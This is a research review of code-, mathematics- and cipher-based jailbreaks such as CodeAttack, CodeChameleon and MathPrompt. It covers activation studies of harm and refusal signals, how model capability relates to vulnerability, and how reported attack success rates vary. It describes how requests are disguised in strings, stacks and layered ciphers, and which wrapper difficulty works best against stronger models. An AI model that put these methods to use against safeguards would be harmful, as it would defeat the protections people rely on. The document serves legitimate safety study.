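The opening words of a response don't fully determine whether it will be harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examines a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that was trained on harmful examples. Of 68 requests that the model initially leaned strongly towards refusing, 52 still led to harmful content. The training had damaged this model's safeguards, so an ordinary model might keep to a refusal more reliably.

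The intent-check explanation doesn't fully fit GPT-3.5. CodeAttack's success rate against that model was highest, at 94%, when the request was written openly in a string, so concealment can't be the only reason the attack works.

The explanation could still hold if the model's check doesn't treat a sentence inside a program as a request. But the check would then be failing on an unfamiliar format, which makes the explanation hard to distinguish from the distance explanation. The completion explanation accounts for the case more simply. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-3.5's activations to test which explanation is right, so the evidence has to come from open models.

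### Whether models represent the harm and answer anyway

When an attack forces the opening words of a reply, models represent the request as harmful but answer anyway. CodeAttack seems to work differently, according to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

Chua and colleagues built on two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal direction in models' activations. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues had found a separate harmfulness direction, which reflects whether the model recognizes harm rather than whether it is about to refuse. Researchers calculate both in the same way:

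$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Each $\bar{h}$ is the model's average activation over a set of prompts, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. Researchers read the activations for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and those for refusal just after it, where the model is about to reply. Chua and colleagues used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then measured how closely the activations for successful jailbreaks matched each direction. They also derived similar directions from the first 32 tokens of the replies.

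The table shows their results for Llama. DAN is the role-play prompt, and PAIR is the method in which one model keeps rewriting the request.

| Input | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| DAN | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Below zero | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |
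| Harmless request | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

Before the model began its reply, a successful CodeAttack prompt looked much like a harmless request. The result was the same for Qwen. This favours the distance and intent-check explanations over the idea that the model detects the harm and completes the program anyway. Some recognition of harm appeared while the model was writing the harmful answer, but too late or too weakly to stop it.

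Chua and colleagues describe the harm signal during the reply somewhat inconsistently. In their main analysis and appendix they call it moderate, but in their discussion of limitations they say the models treat CodeAttack as "fully benign" throughout. The measurements better support the first description. On Llama, however, the refusal signal during the reply fell below zero in the last layers, so the model partly detected the harm while moving further from a refusal.

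The harm signal may appear late because the model has not yet assembled the request when the prompt ends. CodeAttack has the model write the decoding function and work out the task as part of its reply. If this is the cause, a request stored as a string should produce an earlier harm signal than one stored in a stack, because a string needs no reassembly. This would be fairly easy to test.

The near-zero readings don't prove that the models failed to detect the harm. Chua and colleagues calculated their directions from ordinary requests, and a model might represent harm differently when the input is code. They suggest including disguised prompts when calculating the directions. Comparing harmful and harmless requests inside the same CodeAttack wrapper would be an even clearer test. Measuring failed attacks would also help, since CodeAttack succeeded against these models only 35% and 42% of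 the time in the paper's main evaluation.

Probes have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. A probe that misses a wrapped request may have learned the surface features of harmful English, and so fail for the same reason as the safety training.

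The evidence that the harm signal depends on decoding is better for ciphers. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes scored around 60% on five ciphers that the model couldn't read, where guessing would score 50%. After further training taught the model to read the ciphers, the main probe scored nearly as high on them as the 99.9% it scored on plain text. The probe needed no retraining, so in this case it was evidently tracking more than surface features.

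Kwon found a similar pattern in an exploratory test. Encodings that the model couldn't decode, such as Base64 and Morse code, sharply lowered the harm reading, while role-play and past-tense requests left it intact. But a model can't answer a request it can't decode. CodeAttack is harder to explain because the models clearly recovered the requests they answered.

When a model answers an encoded harmful request, it seems to use much the same internal mechanism as for any other harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed the weights most closely tied to harmful answers from two Qwen2.5 models, then tested the models on 150 harmful requests in Base64. The share of responses above a harmfulness threshold fell from 20.9% to 2.0% on the 14-billion-parameter model and from 17.8% to 3.1% on the 32-billion-parameter model.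 A disguise may therefore affect whether a model recognizes a request as harmful without much changing how it produces the answer.

Recognizing a harmful request also does little good if a model has hardly learned to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code model with light safety training. A probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, yet the model rarely refused. Strengthening its refusal direction produced garbled text before any refusals. An attacker may not need a wrapper for a model like this, so a successful attack on it reveals little about how wrappers work.

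Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of activations for MathPrompt or LogiBreak. The English definitions and predicate names in these prompts leave much of the subject readable, so a model might detect the harm earlier than it does with CodeAttack. If it did and still answered, the prompts' distance from the safety data would have to affect whether the model refuses after detecting harm, not only whether it detects harm.

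## Whether stronger coding models are more vulnerable

A model has to understand the code or mathematics that disguises a harmful request before it can answer the request, so better coding skills could make it easier to attack. They could also help it recognize the request's purpose. The best-known evidence that coding skill makes models more vulnerable is a comparison of two Meta models in the CodeAttack experiment.

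### CodeLlama and Llama-2

When the program stored the request as a string, CodeAttack succeeded on 93% of requests against CodeLlama-70b and 40% against Llama-2-70b. Ren and colleagues concluded that CodeLlama-70b's extra training on code had improved its coding skills but weakened its safety, and that training a model for a particular domain may increase the risks in that domain.

The difference is much smaller with the other encodings, at 93% against 90% with queues and 82% against 70% with stacks. A gap of 53 points with strings but only 12 with stacks is strange if coding skill is the cause, because skill should matter most with stacks, which are the hardest to decode, and least with strings. Llama-2-70b could presumably read a request written out in one piece, so it probably just refused more often than CodeLlama-70b did.

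Differences in safety training could explain that result even if coding skill had no effect. Ren and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2 with the Instruct version of CodeLlama, which *Code Llama* (2023) describes as a separate variant meant to be safer as a coding assistant. The two models therefore differ in more than how much code they were trained on. It would help to know how often each model answers the same requests in plain English, but Ren and colleagues do not report this. The CipherChat attack succeeded on 4% of requests against CodeLlama-70b and 0% against Llama-2-70b. This hints that CodeLlama's refusals are slightly weaker in general, but CipherChat did badly on most models in the experiment.

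Further training can also weaken refusals by itself. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets with no harmful content. Both models became less safe, but the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it only to be helpful may conflict with the training to be harmless.

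Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) included coding data in a larger test of the same effect, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In each run, they trained one of seven chat models on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets, then gave it harmful requests in plain English. They repeated each run three times. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

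| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |

Training on coding data weakened refusals in most runs, but training on general instructions weakened them more. A fourth dataset, GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems, left refusals mostly intact except in OLMo-2-13B, where harmful answers rose by 23 to 35 points. So code and mathematics do not seem especially damaging to refusals. The models' activations at the end of a request also separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even in models that answered most of the harmful ones, so the extra training had reduced refusals without damaging the models' recognition of harm.

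CodeLlama-70b had far more training than these short runs, so they show only what could have happened to it. A cleaner experiment would start with one safety-trained model, train one copy on code and another on the same amount of ordinary text, and give both the same requests in plain English and in a wrapper.

### Size and family

Comparing models of different sizes from one family avoids some of these problems, but the results disagree. CodeAttack succeeded more often against Llama-2-70b than against Llama-2-7b with every encoding: 40% versus 33% with strings, 90% versus 88% with queues, and 70% versus 54% with stacks. The smaller model often misread stacks, which easily explains the largest gap, but a difference in ability explains the gap with strings less easily.

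CodeChameleon succeeded less often on larger Llama-2 models. Lv and colleagues report success rates of 86.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model, 76.2% on the 13-billion model and 74.5% on the 70-billion model. Success fell steadily with size for three of the four ways of reordering the words, while the odd-and-even method worked best on the middle model, at 85.5%. One likely reason for the difference from CodeAttack is that CodeChameleon supplies the decoding function, so the small model is at less of a disadvantage. When the words were in reverse order, the smallest model recovered the meaning of 89% of requests and the largest 90%, yet the success rate fell from 70.7% to 46.2%, probably because the larger model refused more often.

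Lv and colleagues conclude that models with better coding skills are more susceptible to CodeChameleon. They base this on the two Vicuna models, which are weaker at coding than the Llama-2 and GPT models and had the lowest success rates, 68.7% and 65.4%. But they also say that coding skills improve with model size, and the attack succeeded less often on the larger models in both the Llama-2 and Vicuna families. Only the GPT models fit their conclusion, and the success rate rose by less than two percentage points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

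Vicuna is also a poor test because it hardly refuses anything. PAIR's rewrites in ordinary language succeeded 97.2% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 90.4% on the larger one. An attacker would do better to ask such a model in ordinary language, because wrapping the request in code makes it harder for the model to follow. Vicuna's lower success rates for code attacks probably reflect weak coding, as Lv and colleagues say, but they don't mean it is a safer model.

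The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the CodeAttack experiment show a clearer pattern. The stronger models were much safer when the request was easy to read, as in a string, but no safer when it was hard to read, as in a stack. With strings, the attack's success rate fell from 94% on GPT-3.5 to 12% on the November 2023 version of GPT-4, but with stacks the two models' rates were almost equal. Claude-1 and Claude-2 followed the same pattern. Ren and colleagues conclude that a more powerful model is not necessarily safer, which is true, but whether it is safer depends heavily on the encoding.

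MathPrompt's results run in opposite directions at different companies. The table gives the share of 120 questions on which it succeeded.

| OpenAI model | Success rate | Anthropic model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 66.7% | Claude 3 Haiku | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5% | Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% |

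The most vulnerable of the four OpenAI models was GPT-4o, the company's leading model at the time, while the most vulnerable Claude model was Haiku, the smallest. Bethany and colleagues sensibly conclude that there is no clear link between a model's size or ability and its resistance. The differences between each company's models are too large to be noise, since the highest and lowest OpenAI models are 22 questions apart and the highest and lowest Anthropic models are 26 apart.

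The trend among OpenAI's models may have less to do with ability than it seems. GPT-4o mini is a small model, but it was more vulnerable than GPT-4 Turbo, so vulnerability tracks release date better than ability. GPT-4o also wrote the experiment's mathematical problems, and a model may interpret problems in its own style more easily. Bethany and colleagues could have checked this by having a Claude model write a second set.

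Results for Google's models add little evidence on whether stronger models are more vulnerable. With the safety filter off, MathPrompt succeeded about equally often on Gemini 1.5 Pro (75.0%) and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash (73.3%).

### Simple and complex wrappers

If strong models resist easy wrappers but not hard ones, complexity should affect weak and strong models differently. Cheng and colleagues tested this with three versions of their attack on code completion tools, which they also ran on three general OpenAI models. The first version put the request in one variable name, the second split it across several, and the third also buried the sensitive words in a long, harmless sentence.

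| Version | Copilot | Amazon Q | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request in a name | 99.4% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 23.8% | 36.5% |
| Request split across variables | 41.3% | 22.3% | 33.8% | 16.3% | 41.3% |
| Sensitive words also buried | 28.8% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 40.0% |

Cheng and colleagues claim that complex wrappers work less well than simple ones on the weaker systems, and as well or better on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They are clearly right about the weaker systems, since splitting the request cut the success rate by half or more on Copilot, Amazon Q and GPT-3.5. They are also right about GPT-4o, whose rate rose from 36.5% to 41.3%, but not about GPT-4, whose rate fell by about a third, from 23.8% to 16.3%.

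Even the increase on GPT-4o amounts to only about four of the 80 requests. The five runs of each request are not independent tests, so chance could explain a change of this size.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that added complexity lowers the attack's success rate more on weak models than on strong ones. Burying the sensitive words cut the rate on GPT-3.5 nearly in half, from 33.8% to 17.5%, but lowered it by only 1.3 percentage points on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues think the weaker models imitated the surface of the code without following its logic.

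The drop in attack success on GPT-4 may have a different cause. The more complex versions also began with a comment in the style of older role-play jailbreaks, which a developer could easily have trained a model to refuse. Testing these versions without the comment would show whether the drop came from splitting the request or from the comment.

### Refusal and understanding

A simple model makes sense of much of this. An attack can fail because the target refuses, or because it doesn't refuse but misreads the request. The success rate is therefore

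$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{understanding} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The formula assumes that a model that understands the request and doesn't refuse will answer it. It counts as a refusal any case where the model deliberately swaps the request for something harmless.

A model's ability affects both whether it refuses a disguised request and whether it can answer it. A weak model rarely does either, partly because it can't tell what the request is. A stronger model understands more of these requests, which helps the attacker, but it may also recognize more of what it should refuse, which helps the developer.

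In a hypothetical example, three versions of the model that is supposed to refuse recipes receive a program that hides the lentil soup request. All the numbers are invented.

| Version of the model | Does not refuse | Understands, given no refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Middling | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Strong | 30% | 98% | 29% |

Vulnerability rises with ability and then falls. The weak version usually misreads the program and writes about something unrelated to soup. The mid-level version recognizes the task as a recipe but seldom as something it was trained to refuse. The strong version interprets almost all the programs correctly and refuses most of them.

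Now suppose the attacker uses a harder wrapper. The weak version almost never understands it, so the attack almost never succeeds. The middle version refuses 5% of requests and understands 40% of the rest, so the attack succeeds 38% of the time. The strong version still understands 90% of the requests it doesn't refuse, but it refuses only 20% because the harder wrapper gets past its safety training more often. The attack now succeeds 72% of the time, the highest rate of the three. Whether a stronger model is more vulnerable therefore depends on the difficulty of the wrapper, which the attacker can choose.

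This would explain why GPT-4 was much safer than GPT-3.5 against strings but not against stacks. However, the formula can fit any result if the numbers are chosen to suit it. Testing it requires measuring refusals and misreadings separately, which few experiments on wrappers have done.

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, come close to testing whether stronger coding models are more vulnerable, though they used a cipher instead of code. Their prompts replaced the harmful words of a request with harmless ones and included a list for translating them back. They tried prompts on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the results for 382 prompts by hand, recording whether the model complied and whether it understood the question. They counted a refusal as understanding.

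When the whole prompt came in one message, 21.0% of attempts succeeded. Among those the models understood, the rate was 28.7%. Some prompts also told the model to reply in a Caesar cipher, and comparing them with the others gives a rough estimate of both parts of the formula.

| Requested reply | Success rate | Success rate when understood | Estimated share not refused | Estimated understanding, given no refusal |
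|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 21.7% | 22.9% | 27% | 81% |
| Caesar cipher | 20.2% | 38.6% | 68% | 30% |

For ordinary replies, dividing 21.7 by 22.9 gives an estimate that the models understood about 95% of the attempts. Subtracting the 21.7% that succeeded leaves about 73% that they understood but refused or deliberately avoided, so they did not refuse the other 27% or so. This assumes that the models understood every request they answered, and it ignores ambiguous cases. Gibbs and colleagues counted unreadable replies as failures to understand, so "understanding" also includes being able to write in the cipher.

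On these estimates, asking for a ciphered reply made refusals far less common but misunderstandings far more common, so the overall success rates were nearly the same (21.7% and 20.2%). A model that could write the cipher easily would misunderstand less often, which would make it more vulnerable unless it also refused more often.

Stronger models generally understood more of these prompts. Claude 3 Opus understood 93.5% of those sent in one message, compared with 52.2% for Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger Llama 3 model understood 93.5%, compared with 67.4% for the smaller one. GPT-4o was an exception, at 52.2% compared with 77.1% for GPT-4. But refusals count as understanding, so a model that refuses more often scores higher than an equally capable one.

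### Ciphers of adjustable difficulty

Ciphers are useful for testing the model further because researchers can change their difficulty step by step. *Three Minds, One Legend* has the cleanest comparison. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, which avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between models.

The experiment scrambled each request with one to six ciphers. Both with and without reasoning, the model recovered less of the original text with each added cipher, while the attack success rate rose and then fell. The rate peaked at two ciphers without reasoning and at three with reasoning, where the peak was higher, above 65%. Reasoning made the model more vulnerable whenever two or more ciphers were used, but seemed to help it resist requests scrambled with only one. The formula predicts this pattern if reasoning helps the model both to read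 requests and to recognize the easy ones as harmful.

Handa and colleagues found a similar pattern across models. They encoded requests with a substitution cipher like the one Gibbs and colleagues later adapted, then reversed the letters of each encoded word. The table gives the share of 50 requests that each model decoded correctly and the share for which it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | One layer: decoded | One layer: harmful | Two layers: decoded | Two layers: harmful |
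|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

With one cipher layer, all four models could decode most of the requests, and GPT-4o, probably the largest, was the safest. Adding a second layer reversed the order. GPT-4o could still decode the requests and became much more vulnerable, while the other three no longer could and became less vulnerable. Handa and colleagues also note that when two models decode a cipher about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer.

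GPT-4o also failed when the second layer shifted letters along the keyboard and covered both the request and the translation list. It decoded nothing correctly and gave harmful answers to only 8% of requests. Its rate of harmful answers went from 40% to 78% to 8% as the cipher changed.

The bottom row of the table does not fit this account well. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the two-layer requests but still gave harmful answers to 46%. The model may have understood the requests roughly enough to answer them, but the nudging sentence in the prompts may also have helped. With that sentence and no cipher, the same model gave harmful answers to 66% of requests, compared with 48% for the larger Llama, 8% for Gemini and none for GPT-4o. The smaller Llama refused so few of these requests that adding two layers of cipher reduced its harmful answers. For GPT-4o, the ciphers must account for nearly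 all of the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues make the strongest claim about ability, that their invented letter codes work better on more capable models. In their tests on 35 requests, the codes' peak success rate was highest on the most capable model in each family.

Their larger test, on 320 HarmBench requests, only partly supports the idea that stronger coding models are more vulnerable. With 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.1% against Claude 3 Haiku and 78.1% against Claude 3 Opus. But it succeeded less often against GPT-4o (59.1%) than against the weaker GPT-4o-mini (64.1%), even though it used the same kind of code on both and made slightly more attempts on GPT-4o. The gap was wider on 50 AdvBench requests, with 66% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-4o-mini, though GPT-4o-mini faced more attempts in that test. GPT-4o may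 have had better safety training.

The code settings that worked best are more persuasive evidence than the success rates. The best code for Claude 3 Haiku replaced letters with other letters, while the best codes for Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced them with two-digit numbers, which are harder to learn. The most effective difficulty therefore seems to increase with a model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed completely when every letter became a four- or five-digit number, but Huang and colleagues warn that future models may be able to read such codes, which would make them vulnerable to attacks that do not yet work.

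They also propose that a hard code uses up so much of a model's capacity that it does everything else worse, including recognizing harm. They show that models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fall steadily as the code gets harder. The proposal could explain why the strong model in the invented example refuses less when the wrapper is harder. But the model would also refuse less if harder codes looked less like the examples in safety training, and the falling exam scores don't show which explanation is right.

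### Scaling studies of other attacks

Larger comparisons of models and sizes have tested jailbreaks that use no code or mathematics. Some found stronger models more vulnerable, and others found them less vulnerable. The difference may depend on what each attack requires of the model.

*Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) describes an attack that relies on the target's ability to reason about opposites. In each model family tested, the larger model was more vulnerable, by averages of about 12, 8 and 10 points on three sets of requests. The paper suggests this is because larger models are better at following the kind of instructions the attack contains.

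*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) adds a suffix to the request and adjusts it repeatedly until the model complies. The model doesn't have to decode anything. The attack eventually succeeded on all 40 models tested, so the useful measure is how many rounds it needed. Larger models generally took more rounds, though there were exceptions and the kind of safety training also mattered. The Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters took an average of 1.95 rounds, and the one with 32 billion took 55.61. Together, these two results suggest that larger models are harder to jailbreak when the attack needs no special understanding, but sometimes easier when it does.

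The attacker's ability may matter as much as the target's. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) used language models to attack other language models, in more than 600 combinations. Success depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target. Stronger attackers did better, stronger targets were harder to jailbreak, and an attacker lost its advantage once the target was more capable. Four early Llama models were harder to jailbreak than expected from their ability.

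That finding is most relevant to methods where one model writes the wrapper for another, such as MathPrompt and CodeMimicry. If it applies to them, problems written by GPT-4o in 2024 should work less well on much stronger targets, but a newer model could write better ones. CodeAttack uses a fixed template, so it has no attacking model to improve.

### The quality of jailbroken answers

A successful jailbreak may still produce an answer that is garbled or wrong, and so of little use to anyone. Researchers call the loss of quality that a jailbreak causes the jailbreak tax. It is usually a fraction of the model's normal performance:

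$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy under the jailbreak}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

A model that normally gets 60% of exam questions right and gets 45% right under a jailbreak pays a tax of 25%.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how well models answer ordinary exam questions put through a jailbreak. They used 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance (20.4 percentage points of accuracy), while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points) when allowed to think for as long as possible.

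These figures do not measure how often attacks succeed on Opus. A model could refuse 99 of 100 disguised requests and still have almost no tax if its one answer was accurate. Opus also had extended thinking turned on and Haiku did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. But the tax generally shrank across the range of models, so extra thinking is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

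The main reason seems to be decoding ability. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 could not. On the hardest set of questions, decoding success and answer accuracy had a correlation of 0.79. Role-play and similar tricks reduced most models' performance very little. The results are therefore stronger evidence about ciphers than about programs and equations, though a wrapper that a model struggles to read would presumably lower the quality of its answers in the same way.

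Jailbreaks still reduce the performance of strong models somewhat. Across all the models, they lowered performance by about 22% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12% on those that mainly tested recall. Longer jailbreaks generally lowered it more than short ones. In a preliminary test of a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model would therefore keep more of its ability to write plausible instructions than its ability to carry them out.

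Still, a lower jailbreak success rate doesn't guarantee that a stronger model does less harm. An attacker whose jailbreaks work three times in ten on a strong model may learn more than one whose jailbreaks work six times in ten on a weak model that gets the details wrong. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe to release.

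## Repeat tests and results on newer models

Most of the success rates so far come from the researchers who designed each attack. Other teams have since repeated CodeAttack, CodeChameleon and MathPrompt, often as a comparison for an attack of their own. They had little reason to optimize an older method, so their figures may be somewhat low. But they tested newer models, and their results show how much a success rate depends on how researchers measure it.

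### Why published rates differ

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. When Peng and colleagues tried a Caesar cipher on Llama 3 8B, the attack's success rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, but 5% with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 2% with GPT-4.

The same three judges gave similar rates for AIM, an older role-play prompt, on DeepSeek-V3 (66%, 61% and 59%). Models usually refuse a role-play prompt or answer it in plain words, and both outcomes are easy to classify. Ciphers and wrappers often produce garbled or irrelevant responses instead, which a refusal rule misclassifies.

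Judges that read the answers can also disagree. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used five models to judge the same 6,840 responses, which an earlier scorer had flagged as successful attacks. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of them as harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, and the other three between 58.3% and 66.0%. The institute counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five agreed.

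The choice of judge can change which attack looks strongest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, ran 14 published attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-4o was the judge and only the top score on a five-point scale counted as a success, CodeChameleon had the highest success rate, at 12.3%. When the judge was Qwen3Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, CodeChameleon came third at 17.6%, behind past-tense rewording (46.4%) and an attack based on persuasion (38.7%). Those two attacks probably produced many answers that were harmful but incomplete.

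The number of attempts matters too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a single response from "best-of-K", which keeps the highest-scoring of up to $K$ responses. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With GPT-4 as the judge, LogiBreak succeeded on 29% of requests at the first attempt against Llama 3 8B. If every request had an independent 29% chance of success on each attempt, 82% would succeed within five attempts, but only 48% did. Some requests evidently fail almost every time, so extra attempts help less.

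Extra attempts can also help someone who uses no jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 3% of Peng and colleagues' plain requests on the first try and to 13% within five attempts. A comparison is therefore fair only if the plain request gets as many attempts as the attack.

The choice of test set can affect results as much as the choice of judge. When Zhang and colleagues retested MathPrompt's set theory encoding, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 27.7% of HarmBench requests and 52% of JailbreakBench requests, with the same judge and settings.

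Zhang and colleagues also tested a trivial change, pasting each prompt twice in a row. The average rate hardly changed, but in 8 of 56 comparisons the rate shifted by more than five percentage points. The rate for scattered symbols on Llama 3 8B rose from 6.9% to 20.1%. Differences of a few points between two papers therefore mean very little.

Two papers may use the same name for different models, which can make similar results look like a failed replication. Lv and colleagues reported a success rate of 86.6% for CodeChameleon on GPT-4, but they used the November 2023 version, which OpenAI released as GPT-4 Turbo. A table by Liang and colleagues, who took their figures for older attacks from Liu and colleagues, gives 22.3% for GPT-4 and 92.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo figure is the comparable one, and it is fairly close to the 86.6% that Lv and colleagues reported.

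In the same table, CodeChameleon's success rate also varied widely between models, from 92.7% on GPT-4o to 51.5% on GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% (three of 520 requests) on Llama 3.1 405B. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks based on code and ciphers do badly because the tasks are too hard for the models. Difficulty can't easily explain CodeChameleon's 22.3% success rate on GPT-4, since its rate on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was 84.6%.

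### CodeAttack

Cheng and colleagues ran CodeAttack on the same 80 requests they used to test their own attacks. It succeeded 25.0% of the time on GPT-4, 40.0% on GPT-4o and 56.3% on GPT-3.5. They also adapted it for the completion tools, where it succeeded 40.0% of the time on Copilot and 1.3% on Amazon Q.

The GPT-4 figure of 25% is hard to compare with the original because Ren and colleagues' rates on the November 2023 version ranged from 12% with strings to 81% with stacks. Depending on the encoding, 25% could be a large drop or no drop at all. The GPT-3.5 figure is easier to compare because every original encoding scored at least 84% on that model.

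Cheng and colleagues used a later version of GPT-3.5, which may have had better safety training. They also used different requests, which GPT-4 wrote based on OpenAI's usage policy. A quarter of these concerned hate speech, the category that the GPT models resisted best.

In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) repeated the test of all three encodings on 12 models, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Three human experts classified every response, and an answer counted as a success only if it contained specific, usable details. The average success rates were 36% for strings, 40% for queues and 56% for stacks, compared with 51%, 68% and 78% in the original experiment.

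Those averages combine two very different groups of models. Seven were open models with at most 20 billion parameters, which the researchers ran on their own machines. They reached the other five, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, through online services.

| Models | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven run locally | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| Five reached online | 30% | 29% | 76% |
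| All twelve | 36% | 40% | 56% |

On the online models, the stack version worked about as well as it had in 2024, and far better than the string or queue versions. GPT-4 and Claude-2 had shown the same pattern, so this replicates the original finding about stronger models fairly well. The stack version failed mostly on the small models. Its success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was only 12%, compared with 34% for the queue version. Misreading is a likely cause, because Llama-2-7b had also struggled with reversed words.

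By contrast, the encoding made little difference for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, whose rates were 8%, 9% and 8%. The model can presumably read a request stored as a string, so it seems to have refused or deliberately avoided the task.

Wu and colleagues got much lower rates on more recent models. They also used JailbreakBench, and they turned the models' reasoning off, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3 Pro.

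| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 71.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.0% | 51.7% |

CodeAttack's rates on the same four models were still low, between 0.8% and 15.3%, when judged by Qwen3Guard, which also counted partly harmful answers, so the strict judge is not the main reason for the low rates.

The encoding may better explain the drop. Wu and colleagues tested versions of CodeAttack in Python, C++ and Go. Ren and colleagues stored the request as a string in their own C++ and Go versions, and strings were the weakest encoding against strong models. If Wu and colleagues did the same, their results should be compared with the 30% that strings achieved on the five online models, not the 76% for stacks. The drop would still be large, but it would not show that stacks have stopped working.

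Developers may also have trained their models on the attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well because companies patch attacks that circulate widely. They therefore rebuilt published methods in new wording for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a set of tests by the research organization FAR.AI. CodeAttack would be easy to train against because it uses one fixed program that has been public since 2024. But the results don't show whether developers did so, because CodeChameleon's prompts have been public for just as long and still worked on three of the four models.

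Earlier repeats on other models fall between these results. CodeAttack averaged 28% in the CodeMimicry experiments. Chua and colleagues got 35% on Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas got with queues.

### CodeChameleon

CodeChameleon has remained much more effective. Joo and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and it had the highest success rate of the earlier attacks on every model. Of the 14 attacks Wu and colleagues tested, it had the highest average success rate, at 51%. On GPT-5.2 it succeeded 69.3% of the time, more than twice the rate of any other attack.

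Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Paradox*, used all 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model | CodeChameleon's success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 57.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% |

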